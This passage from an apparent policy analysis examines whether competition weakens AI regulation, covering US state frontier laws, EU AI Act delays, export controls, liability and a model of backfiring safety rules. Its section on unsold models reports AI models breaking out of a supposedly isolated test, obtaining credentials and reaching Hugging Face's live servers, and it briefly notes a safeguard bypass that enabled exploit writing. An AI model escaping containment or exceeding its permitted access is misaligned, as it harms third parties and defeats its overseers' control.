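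Congress has not enacted the draft or any other general override of state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC says that neither a president nor a federal agency can erase those laws. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the group has contested every attempt since December 2025. EPIC is largely right about executive orders, which can't repeal a state statute by themselves. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think a federal standard has become possible.

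Most US states have been raising their AI standards, so they don't appear to be in a race to the bottom. The pressure to weaken those standards has come from the federal government, which cites competition with China, and from companies that would prefer one set of rules.

### Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three states now have laws aimed specifically at frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Center Forward (2026), it requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures for advanced models and to report serious incidents, and it protects employee whistleblowers. The law aims to prevent harms such as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

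New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026), it requires developers to publish safety plans and report catastrophic incidents, under the supervision of the state's financial regulator. Illinois went further with SB 315, which largely follows the other two laws but also requires developers to hire independent auditors from 2028. Fortune (2026) explains that the auditors will check whether a company complies with its own safety policy. They could therefore do little about a company whose policy requires almost nothing.

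The three laws match closely, and CSIS sees a consensus emerging around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. However, the states reached this consensus partly by dropping their strictest ideas. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made it easier to sue developers that neglected precautions against catastrophe. Newsom noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but the main reason he gave was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how later state bills moved from liability towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047.

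New York also weakened its AI bill. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Hochul's amendments removed that prohibition and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. She presented the result as a common benchmark with California. A shared standard makes compliance cheaper and removes one reason for developers to prefer one state over another, but New York got it by matching California's milder law.

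In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that state laws could impose burdensome requirements and undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. A year later it endorsed the Illinois bill. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by Engine, a group that represents start-ups, reports that OpenAI called the process a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard for the whole country. The company already had to obey California's law and would soon have to obey New York's, so a third law on the same pattern would add little to its burden. Companies may therefore resist the first law of a given type much harder than the third.

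### Europe delays some duties and enforces others

In November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, initially without penalties. France and Germany each had a young company, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, that hoped to rival American developers. The proposal is one of the clearest attempts by governments to weaken an AI rule for the benefit of domestic developers. It mostly failed, and the final Act imposed binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, though lighter ones for many open models.

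In February 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, presented the broader easing of AI rules as support for Europe's competitiveness. On the day the Commission announced the withdrawal, US Vice President Vance had warned at a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

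The largest change came in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and left other duties unchanged.

| AI Act rule | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
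| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | None | December 2026 |

The regulation's preamble attributes the postponement to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, which had made compliance harder than expected. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first finished standard only in October 2026, two months after many companies would have had to comply. These delays would have made a postponement reasonable even if Europe had no foreign competitors.

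The regulation also makes changes that late standards can't explain. It narrows the definition of a safety component, so fewer systems count as high-risk. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure it. These changes belong to a wider programme of simplification that followed Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Carrier Management (2026) says the programme aims to help businesses catch up with American and Asian rivals. *Why the EU rewrote its landmark AI law* adds the critics' explanation, that American technology companies lobbied for the changes and promoted the competitiveness argument. Both explanations could be true, since lobbying works best when officials already find the argument convincing.

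People who wanted deregulation were disappointed. Axel Voss, a conservative member of the European Parliament, said that the only substantial deregulation was an exemption for certain industrial products. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". *The EU simplified its toughest AI law* (Kiorri, 2026) quotes critics on the other side, who saw a concession to Big Tech. The 16-month delay is more than cosmetic for people rejected by a faulty hiring system in 2027, but the EU has kept the law and added a ban.

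The first row of the table matters most for the objection. The law firm Steptoe points out that the regulation didn't suspend the duties for general-purpose models, which are the duties that apply to frontier developers. The Commission gained the power to fine those developers in August 2026, and the regulation also gives its AI Office broader enforcement powers, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. If Europe had mainly wanted to attract frontier developers, it would probably have relaxed these rules first. Instead, it relaxed rules that also affect banks, hospitals and manufacturers, which it already has in large numbers.

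### Britain waits

Britain's Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful AI models but kept putting the bill off. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers were delaying it to stay in line with the Trump administration. By June they were discussing a longer delay and a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Abiri adds that policymakers feared overly prescriptive rules would scare off investment. In the summer of 2026, Schwab and colleagues still found no binding duty in Britain to test models.

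Britain is probably the best example of competition holding back a rule on frontier developers. As a medium-sized country that wants foreign investment, it waited for a larger country to act first, much as it did with bank capital. But ministers had other reasons to hesitate, including a bitter dispute between AI companies and musicians over copyright. They also held off on creating a duty rather than weakening an existing one, so a record that included only laws passed and repealed would miss the case.

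### China softens a draft and keeps regulating

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. A draft that April would have required approval for a wide range of services and made companies guarantee that their models' output was true. The final version dropped both requirements, according to Abiri. Reuters called it "far less onerous" and took it as a sign that Beijing wanted to support the industry. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China is deliberately lenient to give its companies a short-term advantage.

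The remaining requirements were still substantial. Companies that offer AI services to the public must register their algorithms, pass a security assessment and respect "core socialist values". Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, Ernie Bot, for about six months while regulators assessed it. The process seems to have become easier for later applicants. Most leading models cleared it within weeks once the paperwork was standard, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Since September 2025, companies must also label AI-generated content.

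China loosened its rules once, before they took effect, and has added to them since. Competition is a plausible reason for the loosening, though Beijing publishes little about how it makes such decisions. The rules also protect the Communist Party by helping it control information, including criticism of the Party, which it would want to do whatever other countries did. The fact that China has kept them is therefore weak evidence that a government will keep safety rules under competitive pressure.

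### Does deregulating to win make sense?

Even if governments weaken AI rules to compete, they may be wrong to do so. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* sets out three assumptions that must all hold for a country to become safer by dropping safety rules to win a race.

Abiri disputes the idea that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, arguing that leads in AI disappear within months. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the American lead over China fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on a test of general knowledge and from 24.3 to 1.6 on a test of mathematics. The lead shrank even though the United States had roughly ten times as much computing power for AI and attracted $109 billion in private investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

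These figures exaggerate the change because both tests were close to their ceilings. Abiri is right that no capability stays exclusive for long, but the leaders have stayed a few months ahead since 2023. A supporter of deregulation could be satisfied with that lead.

The second assumption is that safety rules slow companies down enough to matter. Abiri challenges this with examples from several industries. IBM cut its data clearance time by around 60 per cent after adopting common standards for recording where data came from. Companies that tested products under the supervision of Britain's financial regulator won authorisation 40 per cent faster than usual and attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. After an American law let drug companies pay fees that funded more reviewers, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9.

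Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. IBM adopted its standards voluntarily and reported the results itself. The British regulator chose which companies to admit, and may well have chosen promising ones. Abiri also cites a survey in which investors asked for clearer regulation, but it was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, not AI. And 9.9 months is a great improvement for a drug company, but a delay of that length for every AI model would use up the whole American lead. The examples show that good administration reduces the burden of regulation, but not that strict rules impose no burden, and Abiri accepts that bad rules do harm. After the 2008 financial crisis, new American banking rules added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs, and small banks suffered most.

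Abiri is more persuasive when comparing the United States with China and Europe. China also regulates AI, as the Ernie Bot delay shows, so American companies would not be racing an unregulated rival. Europe's lag in technology also has causes other than regulation. Abiri draws on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration more than digital law.

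The third assumption is that getting ahead makes a country safer even after counting the new dangers. Abiri considers these dangers over three periods. In the near term, deregulation removes defences, such as labelling and liability rules, against cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation. In the medium term, it removes checks that make biological weapons harder to obtain, such as the screening of DNA orders. In the long term, it encourages countries to deploy systems they can't control. Most of this is reasoning about what could happen, so it can't establish how large the dangers are.

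A short lead can also be useful, as Mythos Preview was to defenders before open-weight models caught up. But a country can get that benefit without giving up safety tests, because a company can help defenders with a model it hasn't yet released.

Abiri's argument, if correct, weakens the case for a treaty. If careful regulation costs a country almost nothing and makes it safer, each country should regulate regardless of what the others do, like the governments in the two-country game that had little business to gain. The argument for coordination therefore depends on regulation being expensive, although few of the people who think it is expensive want a treaty.

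### The case that compliance helps foreign rivals

ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* argues that regulation is expensive. ITIF is a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies. It reports that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours, or a year's work for 355 engineers, complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. Microsoft delayed its AI assistant in Europe because it was unsure what the law required. American companies have paid 83 per cent of fines under the EU's privacy law, though they supply only 10 per cent of the relevant imported services. Chinese language models raised their share of the world market from 3 to 13 per cent in the two months after R1's release.

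These are real costs, but they don't support the conclusion well. Meta had about 74,000 employees at the end of 2024, so 355 engineers were roughly one in 200 of its staff. The comparison between fines and imports is misleading, because American technology companies make much of their European sales through Irish subsidiaries. R1 was cheap and free to download, which explains its sudden popularity better than Europe's compliance burden does. ITIF also writes that Chinese companies face no comparable burden at home, without mentioning China's registration and security assessments. And its figures come from competition and privacy law, so they are weak evidence of what it costs to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

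The evidence is better for smaller companies. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) studied Google's app store and found that the EU's privacy law drove out about a third of the apps and roughly halved the number of new ones. A fixed compliance cost that is trivial for Meta can put a developer with two employees out of business. This is a good reason to exempt small companies from AI safety rules, as the state frontier laws largely do, but it is a weak argument for exempting companies that spend billions on a model.

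ITIF's complaint about the laws of American allies, including Japan, South Korea, Brazil, Britain and the EU, is also an example of pressure on governments. Abiri describes Washington pressing allies to deregulate. A government that gives in may be trying to avoid a trade dispute rather than attract developers. Its rules get weaker either way, but a common standard among the countries that host AI companies would not help if the most powerful of them was demanding weaker rules.

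### More rules, but few expensive ones

In most places, frontier developers face more duties now than they did in 2023, whereas a race to the bottom in standards should have left them with fewer.

| Jurisdiction | Rules for frontier developers at the end of 2023 | Rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Report large training runs and test results | Voluntary access for government testing, alongside some use of export controls |
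| California | None | Publish safety plans and report incidents |
| New York | None | Similar duties from January 2027 |
| Illinois | None | Similar duties, with outside audits from 2028 |
| European Union | None in force | Test models with systemic risk, reduce large-scale risks and report incidents |
| United Kingdom | None | No binding duty to test models as of summer 2026 |
| China | Register public services and pass a security assessment | The same, plus labels on AI-generated content |

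Premise (5) is therefore false as a description of the overall trend. According to the slow-progress case, governments will tighten their rules as models become more alarming, and the states, the EU and even the Trump administration have done so to some extent.

The evidence supports a weaker version of the premise, which is that competition seems to discourage governments from adopting burdensome rules more than it leads them to repeal lighter ones. The proposals that would have burdened developers most, such as New York's ban on unreasonably dangerous releases and California's stronger liability, never became law. The rules that did pass mostly require practices that leading companies had already adopted voluntarily. This is a serious problem if safety eventually requires a developer to delay or abandon a model, because no government in the table yet has a standing rule that would require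 the developer to do so.

Outside frontier models, AI rules seem to be diverging more than racing to the bottom. The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk uses, while American states are passing new ones on chatbots and China is concentrating on regulating content. These differences reflect local politics at least as much as competition for business.

A fair test would have to separate competition from ordinary lobbying, since a company can talk legislators out of a rule even if it has nowhere else to go. One way is to check whether governments with many AI developers, which have more to lose, regulate them more gently than governments with few, as premise (5) implies. Illinois, which hosts no leading developer, has the strictest of the three state laws, and France and Germany tried to protect companies of their own, so all three fit the premise. California doesn't fit, because it has more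 to lose than anywhere else and was the first state to pass a frontier law. These cases are too few to settle the question.

The test would also have to measure what rules make companies do, because a strict law that nobody enforces is weak in practice. It would have to count proposals that governments abandoned as well as laws they changed, and include at least one rule that was expensive to obey.

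Two deadlines should provide better evidence. The EU's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin in December 2027. If governments postpone them again after the standards are ready, competition will be a more likely explanation than it was in 2026. Illinois's audits begin in 2028. Premise (5) will look weaker if California and New York copy them, and stronger if Illinois postpones them, as Colorado did with its law.

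## What one country's law can still bind

Most countries have no frontier AI developer, so the value of their AI laws depends on what those laws can do about companies, models and attackers abroad. Every government decides who may sell to its residents, what its companies may export and how people within its borders may use AI. A country with a large market, a scarce product or good defences can use these powers to influence foreign developers or limit the harm they cause.

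### Conditions for selling in a large market

A market access condition is a rule that a foreign product must meet before anyone may sell or use it in a country. A developer that moved from Paris to Dubai would escape French rules on what happens in its offices, but it would still have to meet European rules on any model it sold in France.

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU sets standards for much of the world without treaties or other governments' cooperation. Companies that adapt a product for Europe often sell the same version elsewhere, and foreign governments often copy the European rule. The idea extends Vogel's California effect from American states to the world. Bradford (2021) gave five conditions for the effect in an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*.

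1. The market is too large for companies to give up.
2. The government has the expertise to write good rules and the power to enforce them.
3. It wants stricter rules than other governments do.
4. The rules apply to something that can't easily move, such as consumers. Capital can leave.
5. Companies prefer to follow one standard everywhere, whether for technical, legal or financial reasons or to protect their brand.

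The contrast between consumers and capital matters for AI because a developer can move a training run to Southeast Asia, as Alibaba reportedly did, but can't move its European customers there.

Suppose a company earns 100 a year, including 20 in Europe, and complying with a European safety rule would cost it 5. Keeping a separate version for Europe would cost another 10. Selling the compliant version everywhere would instead lose it 8 in other countries, where some customers prefer the old version. The company would earn 80 if it left Europe, 85 with two versions and 87 with one, so it sells the compliant version everywhere. If the loss elsewhere were 12, it would keep two versions. If the loss stayed at 8 but compliance cost 25, it would leave Europe, because staying would earn it at most 67.

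A government can't use its market to impose a rule that costs a company more than that market is worth. Europe can probably make developers test their models. But a developer barred from building its next model would lose customers everywhere, and it might well lose less money by leaving Europe.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung applied Bradford's conditions to the first draft of the AI Act. They tentatively expected companies to follow European rules abroad for some high-risk products, such as medical devices and software for managing workers, because making a separate non-compliant version can mean splitting the product early in development and maintaining both versions. They expected a weaker effect from the requirement to tell users they are talking to a chatbot, because companies can easily add such labels for Europeans alone. The EU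 has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so nobody can check the main prediction before December 2027.

Frontier developers usually train one model for the whole world. If a company tests that model for dangerous capabilities to satisfy European regulators, it learns about the risk to everyone else too. But the company can easily switch filters, labels and age checks on in one country and off in another. It can also release a model in America while it finishes the paperwork for Europe, so the rest of the world might benefit from European tests only after the model is in use.

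### How far the AI Act reaches

Under Article 2, the EU's AI Act covers any company that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use in the EU. If a recruiter in Lyon hires a firm in Singapore to rank job applicants with AI, the firm falls under the Act even if its software runs only in Singapore. EU privacy law is narrower. It applies to foreign companies mainly when they offer goods or services to people in Europe or monitor their behaviour.

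The same article exempts military and national security systems, and models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

The Act thus applies to many people whom European officials have little chance of punishing. For example, a fraudster abroad who sends AI-written messages to pensioners in Spain is arguably producing output for use in the EU, but has no European business that officials could fine.

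### What companies did about European rules

In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could "cease operating" there if it could not comply (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*). Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. He had also told Reuters he had heard the draft would be "pulled back", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*. The final Act did impose duties on developers of general-purpose models, and OpenAI stayed.

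Companies have more often delayed a product than left the market. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans in March 2023 but to EU residents only in July, after the Irish privacy regulator asked for more information. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after American ones and blamed the EU's competition rules. In 2024 Meta kept its image-and-text models out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. The models' licence denied Europeans permission to use them, although the weights were online.

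In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding an age check for Italians and a form through which Europeans could object to the use of their data for training. A medium-sized country thus got quick changes from a foreign company. But the changes were easy to confine to Europe, so they did little for people elsewhere.

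These disputes were mostly about privacy and competition law. The best evidence on safety rules comes from the EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and Euronews (2025) quoted its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, as saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. None of the large Chinese developers is on the list.

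Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they have to show their compliance in some other way. Europe has persuaded the leading American developers to accept a detailed set of safety practices, which is more than one would expect from premise (2). The promise was fairly easy to make, since most of them already had safety policies. The companies that haven't signed include Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have published many of the most widely used open-weight models.

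Other governments can also press Europe to change its rules. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made relief from American steel and aluminium tariffs conditional on further changes to European digital rules. Access to the European market helps spread Europe's rules abroad, but European companies also want to sell in America, so the US can use access to its own market to weaken those rules.

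### Models that nobody sells

A company has to meet a market access condition only if it offers a model to others, but a model can also do harm while its developer is testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and wrongly believed that the test environment was isolated. The models obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's live servers.

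Woodward and Rogoyski consider this a failure of containment by the people in charge and argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms on which companies release models. If the victim had been a French company, French courts could have dealt with the damage afterwards, but Europe's rules on AI models would have done little to prevent it.

The gap is smaller for models that a company intends to sell in Europe. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that such a model will pass the systemic-risk threshold, which may be well before release. The duty doesn't cover a model that a Californian company builds only for its own researchers.

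Attackers abroad don't need access to a country's market, but some of them depend on a company that its government can regulate. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it attributed to the Chinese state, using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Because the group was using a closed model, Anthropic could see the activity and close the accounts. US law could require all American developers of closed models to watch for such use. When a group runs downloaded weights on its own computers, the developer can't see the activity or cut off access, so a monitoring requirement wouldn't help.

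### How chip controls work and how they leak

A government that controls a scarce input can influence developers that sell nothing in its territory and never release their models. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them to China. It also claims authority over many chips made in Taiwan, because the factories use American technology. It later extended the restrictions to other countries where buyers might send the chips on to China.

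Nvidia showed how a company can design around such a rule. The 2022 limits applied to chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections on its H100 and sold this version to China as the H800. The United States extended the limits to the H800 a year later, but DeepSeek had enough of them to train V3. Other companies rent restricted chips abroad, and smugglers bring them into China. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

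The exporting government can also relax the controls itself. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. A country that profits from selling an input has an ongoing incentive to allow more sales.

Chip controls limit how much computing a foreign developer has, but they don't require the developer to use it carefully. A Chinese company with half as many chips will build less capable models, but it has no more reason to test them. In most of the race models, a developer that falls further behind takes more risks, although a more secure lead might also allow the front-runner to take more care. A government that wanted foreign developers to be more careful would have to attach safety conditions to its export licences. Those conditions could cover even the models that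 a developer keeps for its own use, provided inspectors could check them.

The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a January 2025 rule that would have made it harder to rent chips abroad, came closer to a worldwide licensing system than anything since. It gave 18 allies easy access to chips, denied them almost entirely to countries under arms embargoes, and capped the computing power that all other countries could import. It also placed the first export controls on the weights of closed models, covering those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Allies subject to the cap objected, and the Trump administration dropped the rule before its main requirements took effect.

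### Two models withdrawn by letter

The legal power behind these controls remained, and on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used it in a letter to Anthropic. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could have access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models, late that night according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the reported trigger was the discovery of a way around the models' safeguards that let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

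On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. Four days later the department withdrew the requirement for both models, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). International users regained access to Fable on 1 July, with tighter safeguards. Bove called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

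The episode is the clearest proof that a national government can still bind a frontier developer without a treaty. Within hours of a single government letter, two of the world's most capable models were out of use everywhere, and Anthropic accepted tighter safeguards before all its customers returned. The letter worked because Anthropic is an American company that keeps its weights private. China's is the only other government with several developers near the frontier to which it could send such a letter.

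The order was also a crude way to make a safety rule. The government published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. The order stretched the law, because American lawyers had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of American software as an export. Businesses that relied on the models had to stop in the middle of their work, and France's president warned that Europeans couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

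Foreign customers who fear another such order have a reason to find a different supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. They also cite the 1990s export controls on strong encryption, most of which the United States gave up by 2000 because the knowledge had spread through papers and free software. Switching to an open-weight model is much quicker than building a satellite system. Moonshot published Kimi K3 less than four weeks after Fable returned.

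### China's power over its own models

China could restrict its own developers in a similar way. Woodward and Rogoyski note that it already has export controls and could restrict later generations of Chinese models. Some governments treat Chinese open-weight models as insurance against another American order. Those governments could lose access to new releases if Beijing changed its policy, for example after someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

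Beijing could also use such restrictions to stop a developer from publishing the weights of a dangerous model. Other countries would then depend on Beijing's judgement of what is dangerous to them.

### Rules on use at home

A government with no chips, no developers and a small market can still regulate the people who use AI on its territory. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave the passenger wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and it could decide the case without knowing who had built the model or where.

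The law can also make a local company liable for a foreign product. Under the EU's revised product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's European representative. This gives those companies a reason to ask the foreign developer for evidence of safety, or to buy from someone else. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that builds such software into a product is liable for that product.

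The AI Act also puts duties on deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, an employer that screens job applicants with AI will have to assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if it appears dangerous. The employer can't avoid these duties by choosing a model from a country with weaker rules.

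Liability works best for harms that a company could pay for. A firm worth $1 billion that risks causing $100 billion of damage can lose only $1 billion, so it will take far too little care. Liability also depends on finding the responsible person. It gives hospitals and banks a good reason to choose safe models, but it won't deter a criminal who is already hiding from the police.

### The case for resilience

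Narayanan and Kapoor propose making attackers' targets harder to damage. In their example, someone asks a model to write a persuasive email. The model has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so its developer can't reliably prevent the fraud without also blocking honest users. An email provider is better placed to stop it because it sees the sender, the link and thousands of similar messages. This defence works no matter who trained the model, so a country can adopt it without any foreign government's consent.

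They also think that nonproliferation can make societies more fragile. If only a few companies may build powerful models, many products depend on the same ones, and a single flaw or failure affects all of them. Restrictions also keep capable tools from defenders. Investing in resilience gives a country some protection even if its guesses about AI turn out to be wrong, while nonproliferation offers little once a capability spreads.

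Cybersecurity offers reasonable evidence for this approach. In July 2025, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw until then, and developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. Woodward and Rogoyski also note that most successful intrusions still use basic weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. But the benefits are uneven, since small organisations may not install even the fixes that already exist.

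The approach is weakest where a single actor can cause very large harm. Suppose a country's defences stop 99 per cent of attempts. If a thousand fraudsters each try to steal $10,000, about ten succeed and the country loses $100,000, which is tolerable. If the attempts are instead to release a dangerous engineered virus, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^n, or about 10 per cent for ten attempts and 63 per cent for a hundred. As the capability spreads, the number of attempts may rise, and the defences would then have to improve just to keep the risk constant.

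Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that nonproliferation would also fail, because a capability that spreads within months can't be held back for long. This is a good argument against relying on nonproliferation alone, but even a year's delay could be valuable against a virus if governments used it to build vaccine factories and screen DNA orders. Resilience is therefore a strong alternative to international rules against fraud and ordinary hacking, but only a partial one against the worst biological attacks.

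### How a weak rule on local firms can backfire

Governments that can't reach a foreign developer may put all their safety duties on the local firms that adapt its models. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how such a rule could make products less safe. In the simplest version of their model, a developer first brings a general-purpose model to safety level b₀. A downstream firm then adapts it for a particular use and raises its safety to b₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Their profits are:

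- Developer: δ × r × b₁ − c₀ × b₀²
- Downstream firm: (1 − δ) × r × b₁ − c₁ × (b₁ − b₀)²

Here r is the revenue per unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. In the table, r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, and the companies split revenue equally.

| Rule | Developer's safety effort | Downstream firm's effort | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
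|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Downstream firm must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Downstream firm must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Downstream firm must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and downstream firm 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the downstream firm adds 0.25 to the product's safety whatever the developer has done, so the developer has to add some itself if it wants a safer product to sell. Under a legal minimum of 0.38, the developer can do nothing, because the downstream firm must then reach 0.38 alone, and the developer's half of the revenue from that product slightly exceeds its profit without a rule. The product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.38 even though everyone obeys the law. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5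 makes the product less safe.

Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak minimum backfires, where "weak" means at or below the level the companies would have reached without a rule. They find that rules on the developer alone don't backfire. A strict rule on the downstream firm alone can also make the product safer, but in the table it leaves that firm with no profit. When strict rules bind both companies, both earn more than with no rule, because each can count on the other to do its part. This may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

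Laufer's Fast Company Middle East article, *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, compares the weak rule to a law that makes restaurants inspect all their ingredients but requires nothing of their suppliers. Laufer also points out that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. Real developers also sell directly to the public and have reputations to protect, so they are unlikely to cut their safety work to zero. The model treats the two companies' safety work as interchangeable. In practice, a small medical software firm can't find every flaw in an AI model it didn't build, so it might be unable to make up for a careless developer, however much it spends.

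The model covers a single jurisdiction, where one regulator could bind both the developer and the downstream firm. A country that hosts no developer may be able to bind only the downstream firm, and rules that bind only that firm can backfire. To add other countries to the model, suppose the regulated country provides a share w of the developer's sales, the developer makes one version for everybody, and downstream firms are alike everywhere. A minimum between 0.5 − w ÷ 8 and 0.5 then backfires, and the developer cuts its effort from 0.25 to 0.25 × (1 − w).

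If the country provides a fifth of sales and sets a minimum of 0.48, the developer cuts its effort to 0.20. Products in that country fall from 0.50 to 0.48, and products in the rest of the world fall to 0.45, even though no other government changes its rules. A country with 1 per cent of sales would have almost no effect on the developer. Small countries can therefore regulate downstream firms with little risk of backfiring, but a market as large as the EU should set strict standards or bind the developer as well, as the AI Act does. A small country that wants more influence over developers could let its firms buy only models that have passed an independent test, which would turn a rule on use into a condition of market access.

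### What each measure stops and misses

A country's law can bind a developer that wants to sell, buy chips or be legally based there. It can also protect people from many of the harms caused by developers it cannot bind. The table shows which kind of arbitrage each measure limits and which kind remains.

| Measure | Arbitrage it stops or limits | Arbitrage it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Market access conditions | Moving staff, headquarters or training abroad while still selling in the country | Using a model only inside the company, giving up the market, or attacking from abroad with downloaded weights |
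| Export controls on chips | Building a frontier model in a country that the exporter distrusts | Renting chips elsewhere, smuggling, or running small models on ordinary hardware |
| Export controls on models | Serving foreign users with a closed model that the home government considers dangerous | Switching to another country's models or to weights that are already public |
| Liability and duties on deployers | Buying a less safe foreign model to save money | Operating anonymously from abroad, or risking more damage than the company can pay for |
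| Rules on downstream firms alone | Adapting an unsafe model for local customers, if the standard is strict | Leaving the safety work to local firms while the developer abroad does less |
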